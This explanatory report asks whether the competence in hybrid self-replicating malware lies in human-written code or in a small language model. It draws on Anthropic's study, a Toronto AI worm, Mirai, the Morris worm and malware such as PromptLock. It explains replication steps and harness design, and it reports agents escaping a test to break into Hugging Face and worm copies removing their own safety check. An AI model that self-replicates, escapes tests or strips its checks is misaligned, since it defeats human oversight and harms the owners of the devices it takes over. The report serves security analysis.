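# Self-replicating software that runs on fixed code with a small AI model for unscripted decisions

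## What the design is and which decisions it leaves to the model

Self-replicating software copies itself from one computer to another, where the copy starts running. For decades people wrote it entirely as fixed code, but research groups have more recently built versions in which an AI language model chooses the actions. The hybrid design uses human-written code for routine steps and a small language model, running locally, for decisions the code does not cover. A step is scripted if a person fixed its actions before release, and open if the model chooses them while the software runs.

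How capable a model the hybrid design needs depends on how much of the work people can script in advance. If they can script most of it, a modest model may be enough, and modest models are free to download. Less capable AI systems might then also escape human control. Most worry has been about very capable ones, because spreading across the internet, paying for it and outlasting the people trying to stop it seem to require a capable agent.

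### Worms, botnets, models and harnesses

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person acting each time. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Such a worm can exploit only a fixed set of software flaws, so repairing those flaws stops its spread.

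A botnet is a set of hijacked devices under common control, and a worm is one way to build one. The Mirai botnet of 2016 could reach only the limited range of devices its makers had prepared for, according to the Czech outlet Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. A later botnet, Kimwolf, hijacked more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

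A botnet usually has someone in charge. In this report, the author writes the software before release, and the operator directs or updates it afterwards. One person can be both, but the distinction matters because a program that needs its operator every week differs from one that could keep running without any further help from its author.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are fixed by training. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and it takes memory and computing power in proportion to the model's size. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. These models have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Anyone can download an open-weight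 model's parameters and run it without the developer's service, so no company can shut it down. A "small model" here means a language model with roughly 30 billion parameters or fewer.

A small AI model is easier to copy than a large one, but its weights still take up gigabytes, while a classic worm is tiny. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert named Watkins, who said that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". Watkins was referring to the largest models, which have hundreds of gigabytes of weights and supporting software.

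By itself, a model only turns text into more text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a fixed order of work. Guan and colleagues built a worm whose harness divides an attack into phases and carries discoveries from one model call to the next. People wrote that harness, so even a system that leaves every interesting choice to the model contains a good deal of human-written code. Hybrid and model-led designs differ in how far they leave the choice of the next action to the model.

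### What a replicator has to do

According to Volný, Anthropic, the AI developer whose October 2026 study set off much of the recent discussion, divides the spread of a model into five steps. The model finds a target on the network, gains the right to run code there, transfers its weights and supporting software, gets inference running on the new device, and tries to repeat the procedure from there.

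Those steps describe spreading, and a replicator that only spreads may not last. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a test suite from the UK AI Security Institute, also covers upkeep. It sorts 201 tasks into four areas: acquiring resources, copying a model's weights out of the system that stores them, getting copies to run on new computers, and persisting on those computers. Stealing weights is largely unnecessary with an open-weight model, because the weights are publicly available to download. The other three areas and Anthropic's steps together give six functions that any self-sustaining replicator has to perform.

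The table shows who or what decides each function, and when, in three designs. "Author" means the author made the choice before release. "Code" means the software picks at run time among branches the author wrote. "Model" means the model produces a choice that nobody had written down beforehand.

| Function | All code | Hybrid | Model-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a machine | Author fixes what to look for; code applies the rule | Code applies the author's rule; model judges cases the rule does not fit | Model, at run time |
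| Gain the ability to run there | Author, before release, from a fixed list of methods | Code works through the author's list; anything beyond the list is an open step | Model, at run time |
| Set up its software | Author writes a routine for each expected kind of device | Code on expected devices; model on unfamiliar ones | Model, at run time |
| Continue from the new copy | Code, automatically | Code, automatically | Harness starts the new copy; model chooses what it does next |
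| Cover its costs | Author picks the source of money or computing power; code collects it | Code makes routine payments; model deals with changed terms or a refusal | Model, at run time |
| Survive removal | Author anticipates the countermeasures; code responds by rule | Code handles the countermeasures the author foresaw; model handles the rest | Model, at run time |

Guan and colleagues distinguish "encoded logic" from "generated logic". Traditional worms run on encoded logic, a chain of actions that stops working when the target differs from what the attacker assumed. A worm with a language model can run on generated logic, which the model composes after looking at the target. The hybrid uses encoded logic by default and generated logic for decisions the fixed code doesn't cover.

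The columns are idealised, and the published prototypes do not fit them exactly. The prototype from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, comes close to the model-led column. Its agent found a weakness in another machine, broke in and set up an inference server there, with a copy of its own harness and instructions, but a person had written both. In Anthropic's network experiment, the researchers left the target devices without password protection, so the test provides little evidence about who or what would have performed the second function.

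The software's running costs depend on where it lives. A worm on hijacked machines uses its victims' electricity and hardware, and Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero. A replicator on rented servers has bills to pay. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions the possibility that an AI worm could cover its costs by selling its inference on a freelancing site. A developer could script sending an invoice, but persuading a doubtful customer to pay it is closer to the kind of unscripted decision left to the model.

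### When a scripted step meets a case its author did not foresee

A household script might pay the electricity bill by opening the supplier's web page on the first of each month, reading the figure beside "amount due" and sending that sum. This works for two years. Then the supplier discovers that it has overcharged the customer, and the page shows a credit of £40 instead of a debt, a case the script's author never thought about.

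If the script checks that the figure is positive, it halts with an error. Without that check, it may drop the minus sign and pay £40 that nobody owes.

A hybrid design adds a small model that the script can call when it detects a problem it can't handle. In the version that halts, the model receives the page, reads the word "credit" and may conclude that there is nothing to pay this month, though it may also misread the page. In the version without the check, the script never calls the model because it has detected no problem. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which steps are routine and which signs of trouble hand control to the model. An unexpected event that shows none of those signs gets the scripted response, however good the model is.

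In the table's middle column, "Model on unfamiliar devices" likewise assumes that the code can distinguish unfamiliar devices from familiar ones.

### Why anyone would combine the two

The plainest reason to rely on fixed code is speed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Anthropic estimated that a small model running on cheap TV boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to get inference working on a new host if it had 9 billion parameters, and 71 to 150 hours if it had 26 billion. Conventional malware can do its work within seconds of arriving, and a conventional worm can spread to tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware notes that conventional malware is this fast only when its assumptions about the target hold. When they fail, it may make no progress at all, so a model that takes two days may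 still be faster.

Fixed code also takes little computing power to run. The 26-billion-parameter model did not fit on any one of Anthropic's TV boxes, so the researchers had to spread it over fifteen of them. Software that consults a model only occasionally does not need one on every machine. In Guan and colleagues' worm, infected machines with a graphics processor already run the model and answer queries from those without one.

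Fixed code is also more reliable than a small model because it does the same thing every time. Guan and colleagues report that models that fit on a single graphics processor often retry approaches that have already failed, lose information before they need it, and write programs with syntax errors. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in Anthropic's own account of its study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that models of 30 billion parameters and under can complete many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when they have to combine them.

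Long tasks are hard for a small model because each step is another chance to fail, and scripting some of the steps reduces that risk. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that one cycle of replication takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the model completes the cycle with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If eight of the steps are scripted and never fail, the probability rises to 0.95², or about 90%.

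That calculation overstates the hybrid's reliability because it treats all ten steps as equally hard. The steps left to the model are the ones the author could not script, and those are presumably the harder ones. If the model succeeds at each of two such steps only half the time, the hybrid completes the cycle 25% of the time, against roughly 17% for a design in which the model does everything. Scripting still helps, but further work on the routine steps cannot raise the hybrid's success rate above 25%. Letting the software retry would improve both figures, provided that a failed attempt does no lasting harm.

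The model gives the software some chance of handling a case for which its author wrote no code. Mirai's code could not handle devices outside its range. Zhou and Freeman's 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware, a setup problem that an author using only code would have to solve separately for each type. It is harder to say how far this carries over to other unexpected cases, because hardware stays the same while the model makes several attempts, whereas a defender can change tactics.

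### Where the idea stands

In the coverage of Anthropic's study, Tom's Hardware describes the hybrid most clearly, as "combining conventional code for routine operations with AI-driven reasoning when unexpected conditions arise". It says this could make malware more adaptable without requiring every hijacked device to run inference all the time. The article does not clearly credit the idea to Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman do not mention it in their summary or introduction, which discuss a replicator that carries or re-downloads its model weights and runs inference on the machines it takes over. In the experiments that Tom's Hardware recounts, a model was given either the whole replication sequence or the job of setting up inference. None of them paired a scripted replicator with a small model for the exceptions. It is safer to read the hybrid as a journalist's inference from the study than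 as one of its findings.

There is also no known example in the wild. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had not yet seen a full rogue replicator as of October 2026. A self-sustaining hybrid would presumably count as one. Guan and colleagues ran their worm inside a contained virtual network. The argument for the hybrid rests on experiments with its parts and on reasoning about how they would fit together.

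Reasoning about this design requires keeping three questions separate. The first is whether the competence lies in the human-written code, the model, or the combination of the two. The second is whether such a system shows autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. The third is how long the system keeps working once its surroundings change.

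How many of the system's actions come from code, whether it can keep spreading without the model, and whether it needs an operator are separate questions. Mirai contained no AI system, and its competence lay entirely in its code. A hybrid of code and model might take 99 of every 100 actions from its script and still die out without the model, if the hundredth action gets it past a change its author did not expect. Counting actions would credit the code with nearly everything and miss this dependence, but removing the model would reveal it. Neither test shows whether the system could do without its operator.

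## The view that the competence lies in the human-written code

A hybrid without its model is an ordinary worm, and ordinary worms have spread across the internet since at least 1988. People who locate the competence in the human-written code argue that if a worm can find machines, get into them and start new copies without a model, then adding a model explains little of the spread. They credit the skill to the worm's author, who solved those problems before release and stored the solutions as code.

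For this to work, the author must have foreseen enough of the machines that the worm will meet. Two well-documented worms suggest that this is a smaller task than the variety of machines on the internet might imply.

### How much variety fixed code has handled

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. He had programmed it to break into machines by exploiting flaws in two common network programs, guessing weak passwords, or using connections between computers that accepted logins from one another without a password. A machine protected against one of these methods might still be vulnerable to another. The main program ran on only two makes of computer, both with versions of Berkeley Unix, so Morris had few hardware differences to handle.

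*Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the number of computers the worm infected within hours at up to 6,000, out of a little over 60,000 on the internet. The 6,000 may be little better than a guess. The programmer Paul Graham, who says he was there when the figure arose, recalled that someone took a tenth of an estimated 60,000. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the worm, found two thousand infected machines within fifteen hours and thought the total was not much higher. Even by Stoll's count, a worm with no AI infected thousands of computers in a day.

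In 2016, Mirai infected a far wider variety of devices, including cameras, video recorders, home routers and printers from dozens of manufacturers. Its operators used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. The devices ran on several chip architectures, or families of processor, each of which needs its own build of a program. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes a crude method of infection. An infected device picked internet addresses more or less at random and tried logins from a fixed list of 62 factory-set names and passwords. When one worked, the device reported it to a server. A separate program then logged in, checked the type of system, and installed the matching build.

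That was enough to infect 11,000 devices in the first ten minutes and 64,500 in the first 20 hours. By Anthropic's estimates, a small model on a cheap TV box would still be setting up inference on its first new host by then. Mirai's population settled at 200,000 to 300,000 and briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November 2016. Even so, Mirai was slow for a worm. Its numbers doubled about every 75 minutes early on, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001, and 9 minutes for Blaster.

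Antonakakis and colleagues found that the mix of infected devices largely followed the market shares and design decisions of a handful of electronics companies, which explains why such a short list of passwords worked on so many devices. A factory-set password works on every camera of the same model whose owner has not changed it, so an author who looks up a few dozen passwords can cover a large part of the market. A small model that could work out how to get into the rare devices the list misses would add little to the total.

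The Mirai study also concludes that "novice malicious techniques" were enough to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet. The competence behind Mirai's spread was all human, but not much was needed, in large part because the devices were poorly secured.

Mirai's infected devices found new victims and reported them, but a separate program on the attacker's own infrastructure installed the malware. Antonakakis and colleagues call Mirai "worm-like", which seems about right. All of the competence was in human-written code, but the operators could still change the part that ran on their infrastructure.

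### What the sceptics of Anthropic's warning add

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech, co-wrote the Mirai study, which Anthropic cites. In October 2026 he said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that botnets were already adaptable, since Mirai worked across routers and cameras with different chips. He said Mirai's adaptability was limited, though, because each new architecture needed human work, at the very least to recompile the program. AI doing that work automatically would be new, but Bailey did not think Anthropic had shown this "in a compelling way".

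He still expects self-replicating models to arrive. He claims they will "redistribute" the work of building botnets. "It's not going to do new stuff," he told Engadget, but it will change the economics between attackers and defenders.

Bailey's remarks support the human-code view better for past worms than for future ones. If a model adapts the program to a new chip at run time, instead of a person doing it before release, the competence for that step has moved to the model, even though the step itself is old. Reducing the effort involved could also matter a lot. Some devices presumably escaped Mirai only because nobody thought them worth a new build, and a model that made new builds easy would remove that protection.

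Bailey also objected to the word "self-replicating". Some of Anthropic's experiments split one model across several devices, whereas a worm, he said, puts a full copy of itself on each machine. The network experiment also supports his objection, because the model that did the spreading did not copy itself to the new machines. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the replication sequence without help from a stronger one. It has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, and it set up a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target.

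Bailey thinks a real AI botnet might look more like a dropper, a small program that gets a foothold on a device and then brings in other code. It would take its instructions from elsewhere in the network. This would fit the human-code view well, since the part that spreads between machines could be short and fixed, but it leaves open who or what writes the instructions.

In a comment in the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said more bluntly that getting a small model to work on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. He considered the study an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Other sceptics have argued that models are too large to move around efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power, according to Geo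 News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

Those objections are about how soon and how badly AI worms could hurt anyone, not about where the competence in such a worm would lie. The objection about size is also weaker against a hybrid, because not every copy needs its own model.

Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, makes a more relevant argument in AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). He found the research unsurprising and in line with similar recent work, and cautioned that nobody had independently verified it. He sees people who use AI to improve their own hacking as the biggest threat at present, and said that "a malicious human being is now supercharged with AI." If he is right, AI mostly improves what malware authors can do before release and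 while they direct an attack, and they stay in charge of both.

Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver, whom the Otago Daily Times also quotes, worries about a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices. Fixed code can't improvise, so his worry is about the unscripted steps of a future worm. It doesn't really conflict with Martin's impatience, which is about the evidence available in October 2026.

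### Malware that already calls a model

Some malware already combines fixed code with a language model, which allows a more direct check of this view. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) lists five malware families with AI features. One is PromptLock, which is ransomware, or malware that locks, steals or destroys a victim's files to extort money. PromptLock turned out to be an academic prototype, which *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

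| Program and status | What the code fixed | What the model decided | Where the model ran | Did the program copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock, academic prototype | Four phases, the tasks in each, and a menu of three attacks | The code for each task, which files mattered, which attack to use, the wording of the ransom note | The researchers' own hardware, separate from the victim's machine | No |
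| PromptFlux, experimental | Installing itself and copying itself to other drives | How to rewrite its own source code | Google's servers | It tried to |
| PromptSteal, in real use | What to collect and where to send it | The exact commands that did the collecting | A hosting service for open-weight models | No report of it |
| QuietVault, in real use | The theft of two kinds of developers' login tokens | Where else on the machine there might be secrets | AI tools already on the victim's machine, which often pass requests to a remote model | No report of it |
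| FruitShell, in real use | Everything | Nothing: it carries text meant to mislead AI security tools, but calls no model | Nowhere | No report of it |

Only PromptFlux tried to spread, by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders, a method far older than language models. It used a language model to disguise itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that PromptFlux was still in development. Its author had switched off its self-update function, and the samples showed no ability to break into a network or device. Google also disabled the accounts behind it, which it could do because the program relied on Google's own model.

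PromptSteal is arguably the most important family, because a group that works for the Russian government used it against targets in Ukraine. Google calls it the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. The model had 32 billion parameters, slightly above this report's limit for a small model. Its contribution was modest, because the malware's author had already decided what to take, and the model turned each request into a command that the program ran without checking. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance.

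PromptLock relied on its model for much more. Raz and colleagues at New York University wrote very little of the harmful code in advance. The program mostly carried task descriptions in plain English, and the model wrote the code for each task on the spot, checked the result and tried again if it had failed. The researchers describe the model as carrying out the whole attack without a human operator, which is fair for the coding but less so for the planning. They had fixed the order of the four phases, from surveying the machine to writing the ransom note, and the tasks in each. For one of the three attacks they also included their own routine in case the model's version failed, so fixed code was the fallback for the model, the reverse of the usual hybrid.

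The group tested two open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, using ten different sets of files for each machine. The larger model ran on a server with two large graphics cards and the smaller one on different hardware. The program sent its requests over a network, so neither model had to fit on the victim's machine. Both models picked the attack that the researchers thought right for each kind of machine, except that the smaller model once picked two. But there were only three kinds of machine and three attacks, so a programmer could have written the choice as a short rule.

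The models did worse at judging which files were sensitive, a task that is harder to reduce to a rule. The 20-billion-parameter model found 78% of the sensitive files on the personal computer and 72% on the company server, but only 38% on the industrial controller, where the larger model did only a little better, at 48%. Raz and colleagues suggest that the models had less knowledge of what matters on a controller, where a file can be vital to the machine without being private. The models' judgement was therefore weakest on the least familiar machine, the sort of case where a hybrid would most need it.

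The larger model also often refused to read the files it had found, which fixed code would not do, and it completed that task in only 10% of runs on the company server. The smaller model seldom refused and completed the task in at least 90% of runs on every machine.

These five programs give considerable support to the view that the competence lies in the code. No model in them chose where a copy should go or worked out how to start it. A person could have done most of the models' work before release, including nearly all of it in PromptLock, since criminals have been writing ransomware by hand since 1989. This is Bailey's redistribution again, in which the model does work that the author could have done.

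But without its model, PromptLock has almost no code that could attack anyone. A person could have written the missing code, but that doesn't mean a person did. And five programs from 2025, four of which were barely designed to use a model's judgement, are weak evidence of what a model could add to replication if somebody built it in for that purpose.

Later evidence is mixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the February follow-up, describes attackers becoming more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware. Such help mostly comes before the malware is released and can end up as fixed code, although "human-written" is a loose description of code that a model drafted. In Guan and colleagues' research prototype, a model directed the worm's attack, but people supplied the replication tools. AFP reports that in July 2026 agents running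 on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. It would be hard to credit that break-in to a script, but it is poor evidence about small models because it involved a leading AI company's own models.

### When the author's assumptions fail

Crediting the code explains success well when the programmer's assumptions hold. This explanation is harder to apply when they don't, as happened to both Morris and the people behind Mirai.

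Morris's worm could check whether a computer already had a copy. He foresaw that administrators might defeat it by making their machines falsely answer yes, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway about one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up on the same machines and made them too slow to use. This disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States. University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days.

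A small model might not have helped the Morris worm. The copying rule worked as Morris had written it, so no error would have triggered a call to the model, as with the bill-paying script that had no check.

Something similar happened to a Mirai variant in November 2016. Its operator, Daniel Kaye, had added a new way into home routers, and it reached 900,000 of them at the German provider Deutsche Telekom. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that the program was buggy and knocked them offline. Kaye later told a court that he had wanted to control the routers quietly and never meant them to stop working. Deutsche Telekom noticed the outage and soon repaired the flaw.

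Defenders of the view can fairly reply that human authors can update their code, as Mirai's did often. Between 7 August and 30 September 2016, 24 different versions appeared in a public malware collection, some with additional passwords for additional devices. Mirai's alleged author then published the source code and announced his retirement, and other people continued to update it. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 48 new password lists between November and the following February. The router attack had bugs, but it coincided with Mirai's peak of 600,000 devices. People made all these adaptations to new conditions without using a model.

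Updates also scale better. Once a person solves a problem, every new infection can receive the solution. A hybrid that meets the same obstacle on a thousand machines may have to solve it a thousand times, and could fail each time, unless its copies share what they learn. This advantage may not last, because Anthropic got copies of a model to leave notes for their successors, and the successors got better at setting up inference over time.

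It is less clear that the updates decided which botnets did well. Antonakakis and colleagues traced 33 separate groups of control servers and estimated the size of the botnet behind each from traffic at one large American internet provider, so their size rankings are rough. The largest botnet showed no sign of having evolved, and another that added passwords very quickly ranked only 19th. These rankings suggest that the ability to adapt, whether it comes from a person or a model, matters less than one would think while unprotected devices are plentiful.

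Devices do not stay unprotected forever. By the end of February 2017, Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. On the network of Telefónica Colombia, which had once held more infected devices than any other, the number fell by 98.5%, probably because the company acted against the botnet. People were still releasing new variants during those months, but these did not make up for the loss.

Appealing to updates also weakens the original claim that the author's skill is stored in the code in advance. If the author has to keep releasing new versions, the code does not hold enough of that skill, and the competence that gets the worm past each new obstacle belongs to a person who is still at work. That description fits Mirai, which had operators with servers throughout, but not a hybrid whose author has been arrested, lost interest or never meant to come back.

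Without an operator, the fixed code would keep working wherever its assumptions still held, as some worms have for years. But if the hybrid got past a change that its author had not foreseen, the fixed code could not explain its success, and there would have been no operator to send an update.

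## The view that the model supplies the competence that matters

People who think the model supplies the competence that matters start with the case where a worm with no operator gets past an obstacle its author never considered, which fixed code cannot explain. They accept that human-written code performs most of the steps in a hybrid. But they argue that the routine steps do little to set one worm apart from another, because they are easy to write and worm authors have been writing them since 1988. They conclude that how far the software gets depends on whatever handles the exceptions.

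In a hypothetical network of 100 machines, 40 match the author's expectations and the script takes over all of them, so making the script more reliable would gain nothing. A small model that succeeds on half of the other 60 brings the total to 70. The code still accounts for 40 machines and the model for only 30, but the total will rise only if the model improves or the author foresees more cases. The model matters even more if some of the 40 ordinary machines can be reached only through an unusual one, because the script alone would never reach them.

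The conclusion changes if the author anticipated 95 of the 100 machines, because even the best model can then add only five. Mirai's targets were similarly predictable, since 62 factory-set logins were enough to infect hundreds of thousands of devices. The view therefore depends on an environment where a script can handle few of the cases it meets. Its main evidence comes from a test network of that kind, which Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built for the worm they described in June 2026.

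### Encoded and generated logic

As Guan and colleagues point out, a worm that runs on encoded logic can carry many prepared attacks and try each one on every machine it finds, but it cannot use a puzzling result to form a new idea about the machine and act on it. In a worm that runs on generated logic, the model can do this and can revise a failed attack, so a repair that blocks one attack doesn't stop the worm from looking for another.

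The researchers planted two kinds of weakness in their network, which allows a fair test of the contrast. Some were documented flaws in particular versions of particular programs. These are listed in a public catalogue, so a worm's author could prepare an attack on each in advance. Others were general kinds of carelessness, such as a reused password or a file that too many people are allowed to change. These take a different form on each machine, so the author can't script an exact attack beforehand.

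The worm did about equally well against documented flaws and general weaknesses. The model identified 80.3% and 82.6% of them respectively, and then gained full control in 52% and 55% of cases. A worm that only looked up known attacks should have done much worse on the general weaknesses, so these figures are probably the study's best evidence that the model was generating attacks and not just retrieving them.

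The two kinds of logic overlap. For a documented flaw, the model often started from published attack code and had to make it work on the target machine. Some of the logic it "generated" was therefore adapted from logic that someone had already encoded.

### What people wrote and what the model decided

The Toronto researchers' code divided an attack into eight phases, from surveying the network to starting a new copy. It checked at the end of each phase that the worm had achieved the phase's goal, so that the model could not proceed from a wrong estimate of how much control it had. The code also limited the effort spent on any one machine and made the model change its approach after repeated failures. It stored discoveries and provided ready-made tools for common actions, such as transferring a file.

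Within those limits, the model made the decisions. It read the survey of a machine, formed a hypothesis about the weakness, drew up a plan and chose the next action. When no existing tool fitted, it wrote new code. Separate calls to the same model criticised the plan and judged whether the attack was making progress.

A hybrid, as described so far, calls its model only when the routine fails. The Toronto worm called its model at nearly every step, hundreds of times for each target, so it is closer to the model-led design. It is good evidence of what a model can contribute when a design relies on it heavily, but weaker evidence about designs that use the model only occasionally.

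All those calls made the worm slow. It took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, whereas Mirai's fixed code infected 64,500 devices in 20 hours.

The model also ran on data-centre equipment rather than a household computer. Guan and colleagues have withheld its name, but they say that it was an open-weight model from 2025, that they gave it no further training, and that it ran in compressed form on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* misleadingly describes it as a model that people can run on "normal computers". A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter. One that needed compressing to fit into 80 GB therefore probably had more than 30 billion parameters, which would not make it a small model by the usual definition here.

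Such hardware is common, though. From Nvidia's revenue and reported prices, Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre processors shipped over four years, and that most of them could hold the model. The worm would have to find one of these processors at a company, a university or a cloud provider. Machines without one could then send their queries to it.

### What happened in the fifteen runs

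The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 hosts. Most were Linux servers and workstations, but four were Windows machines and four were simulated small devices, including a printer and a camera. Each run began from a single infected machine, with no information about the rest of the network and no human help.

On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 of the 33 hosts, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. (The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network that the worm exploited, and several news reports repeat that figure, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.) The researchers checked the counts of exploited and infected hosts by inspecting the machines from outside, rather than relying on the worm's own logs.

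| What the worm had to do | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a machine's weakness | 82% of attempts | Main runs |
| Take full control | 44% of attempts | Main runs |
| Copy itself and start the copy | 88% of machines it controlled | Main runs, with the model running elsewhere |
| Copy itself and start the copy, with control granted at the outset | 93.8% of 32 attempts | Separate test |
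| The same, and install the model as well | 68.8% of 32 attempts | Separate test |

The worm had the most trouble taking control of machines. In 66% of the failures, the model chose a suitable method for the right weakness but made errors in its output, such as mismatched quotation marks in a command or the wrong options for a tool. In another 25%, it recognised the kind of weakness but could not find where it was on the machine. Guan and colleagues conclude that imprecise execution held the worm back more than poor strategy did. Another language model sorted the failures into these categories, so the percentages are less certain than the counts of infected machines.

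People who credit the model can cite this figure because the model was mostly adequate at strategy, which nobody could have scripted. People who credit the code can cite it too, because the model failed most often at details such as placing quotation marks, which fixed code always gets right if its author did. An author could have written those commands for the model, but only by knowing in advance which ones the machine would require.

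The worm made up for its failures by trying again. Across 15 runs, it took control of the easiest target in all 15 attempts, and of the two hardest in one of 49 attempts and one of 54. Trying again helps only if the next attempt differs from the last. A script that fails on an unchanged machine will usually fail there again, but a model may produce a different plan or get the punctuation right. This inconsistency makes a small model unreliable on routine steps, but it helped the worm with hard ones, partly because nobody in the test network was monitoring failed attempts.

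The last two rows of the table concern the claim that the worm could sustain itself. During the main runs, the model did not run on the captured machines. The researchers had 30 graphics processors and wanted to run 15 experiments at once, so they served every copy from a shared pool outside the test network. They tested separately whether the worm could install the model, using five machines to which they had already given it full access. It installed the model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts, while ordinary replication succeeded in 30. The worm could fall back on an existing model when installation failed, so the shared pool probably did not inflate the number of machines infected. Still, no run tested whether the worm could spread while supplying its own computing power.

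### How a harness makes up for missing knowledge

Earlier evaluations had mostly found small open-weight models too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues think those evaluations confused how much a model knows with how well it decides. A large model's parameters store many technical facts. A small model may correctly work out how to get into a machine, then fail because it doesn't know the exact form of the command. They hypothesize that small models already decide well enough, and that a harness can supply much of the missing knowledge by looking up relevant material and giving it to the model when needed.

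Three of the 33 hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, so it could not have learned about them in training. With published advisories to read, the model took full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%, which is better than its average across the whole network. There is no matching set of attempts without the advisories, so the size of their contribution is unknown, but the model could clearly use knowledge it did not already have.

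The worm read only material that the researchers had stored for it, because the test network had no internet connection. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, nevertheless reported that it could read fresh advisories online. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to keep the stored material up to date, or the worm would have to find new advisories itself, which the tests did not examine.

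People wrote the guidance in the harness, so part of the competence seems to have come from them. But guidance, unlike a script, has to be interpreted. Suppose someone adds a note to the bill-paying script's folder explaining that "credit" on an electricity bill means the customer owes nothing. The script will keep paying the wrong sum because it cannot read the note. A model can use the note, provided that the note is in its input at the right moment and the model recognises that it applies. In the Toronto worm, people supplied much of the expertise and the model supplied the judgement about when and how to use it, which is a narrower claim than saying that the model supplied the skill.

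The same team planted the weaknesses and assembled the library of guidance. They drew the weaknesses from public catalogues of common security problems, which makes it less likely that they tailored one to the other, but some of the worm's success may still come from their familiarity with their own test.

Other work supports the general claim that a harness can make a modest model much more effective. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a system for testing network defences in which a model plans broad tasks and specialised software handles the details. This arrangement mattered more than model size. With it, smaller commercial models such as Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 completed attacks in most test networks, while leading models using earlier methods mostly failed. Palisade Research likewise calls the harness a "capability multiplier" in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

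Guan and colleagues go further and endorse the argument that "harness design, not raw model capability, is the binding constraint". This makes their worm awkward evidence for the view that the model supplies the competence that matters. Proponents of the view credit the model because improving it extends the software's reach. If improving the harness extends that reach more, by the same reasoning the people who write the harness deserve the credit.

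A defender of this view can answer that no harness would help a model that could not decide sensibly. That seems right, but a competent model is then only a precondition and doesn't explain why one system does better than another.

The balance between model and harness may also change over time. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a harness for testing network security, asks whether such harnesses are a temporary fix for weak models or will always be needed. If later models can keep track of long tasks unaided, they will do work that the harness does now. Any division of credit between the two would then hold only for the models of a particular period.

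### The replication tools, read in two ways

The study's most disputable finding concerns replication. At first the model kept making errors when it tried to set up the worm's software on a new machine, especially on machines with few programs installed. So the researchers wrote dedicated tools that package the worm, install what it needs and start the new copy. With these tools, replication succeeded on 88% of the machines the worm controlled.

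On one reading, this shows that the human-written code matters more than the model. A program is a worm because it copies itself, and the model could not do the copying reliably. Copying became reliable after people scripted it.

Guan and colleagues say that the tools moved the model from writing low-level commands to "high-level troubleshooting" rather than replacing it. Operating systems vary too much for any one installation routine to work on all of them. When the routine fails, perhaps because a permission or a piece of supporting software is missing, the model has to find out why and adapt the routine. Copies of the worm also sometimes edited the worm's code, uninstructed, to remove a safety check that had stopped new copies from starting.

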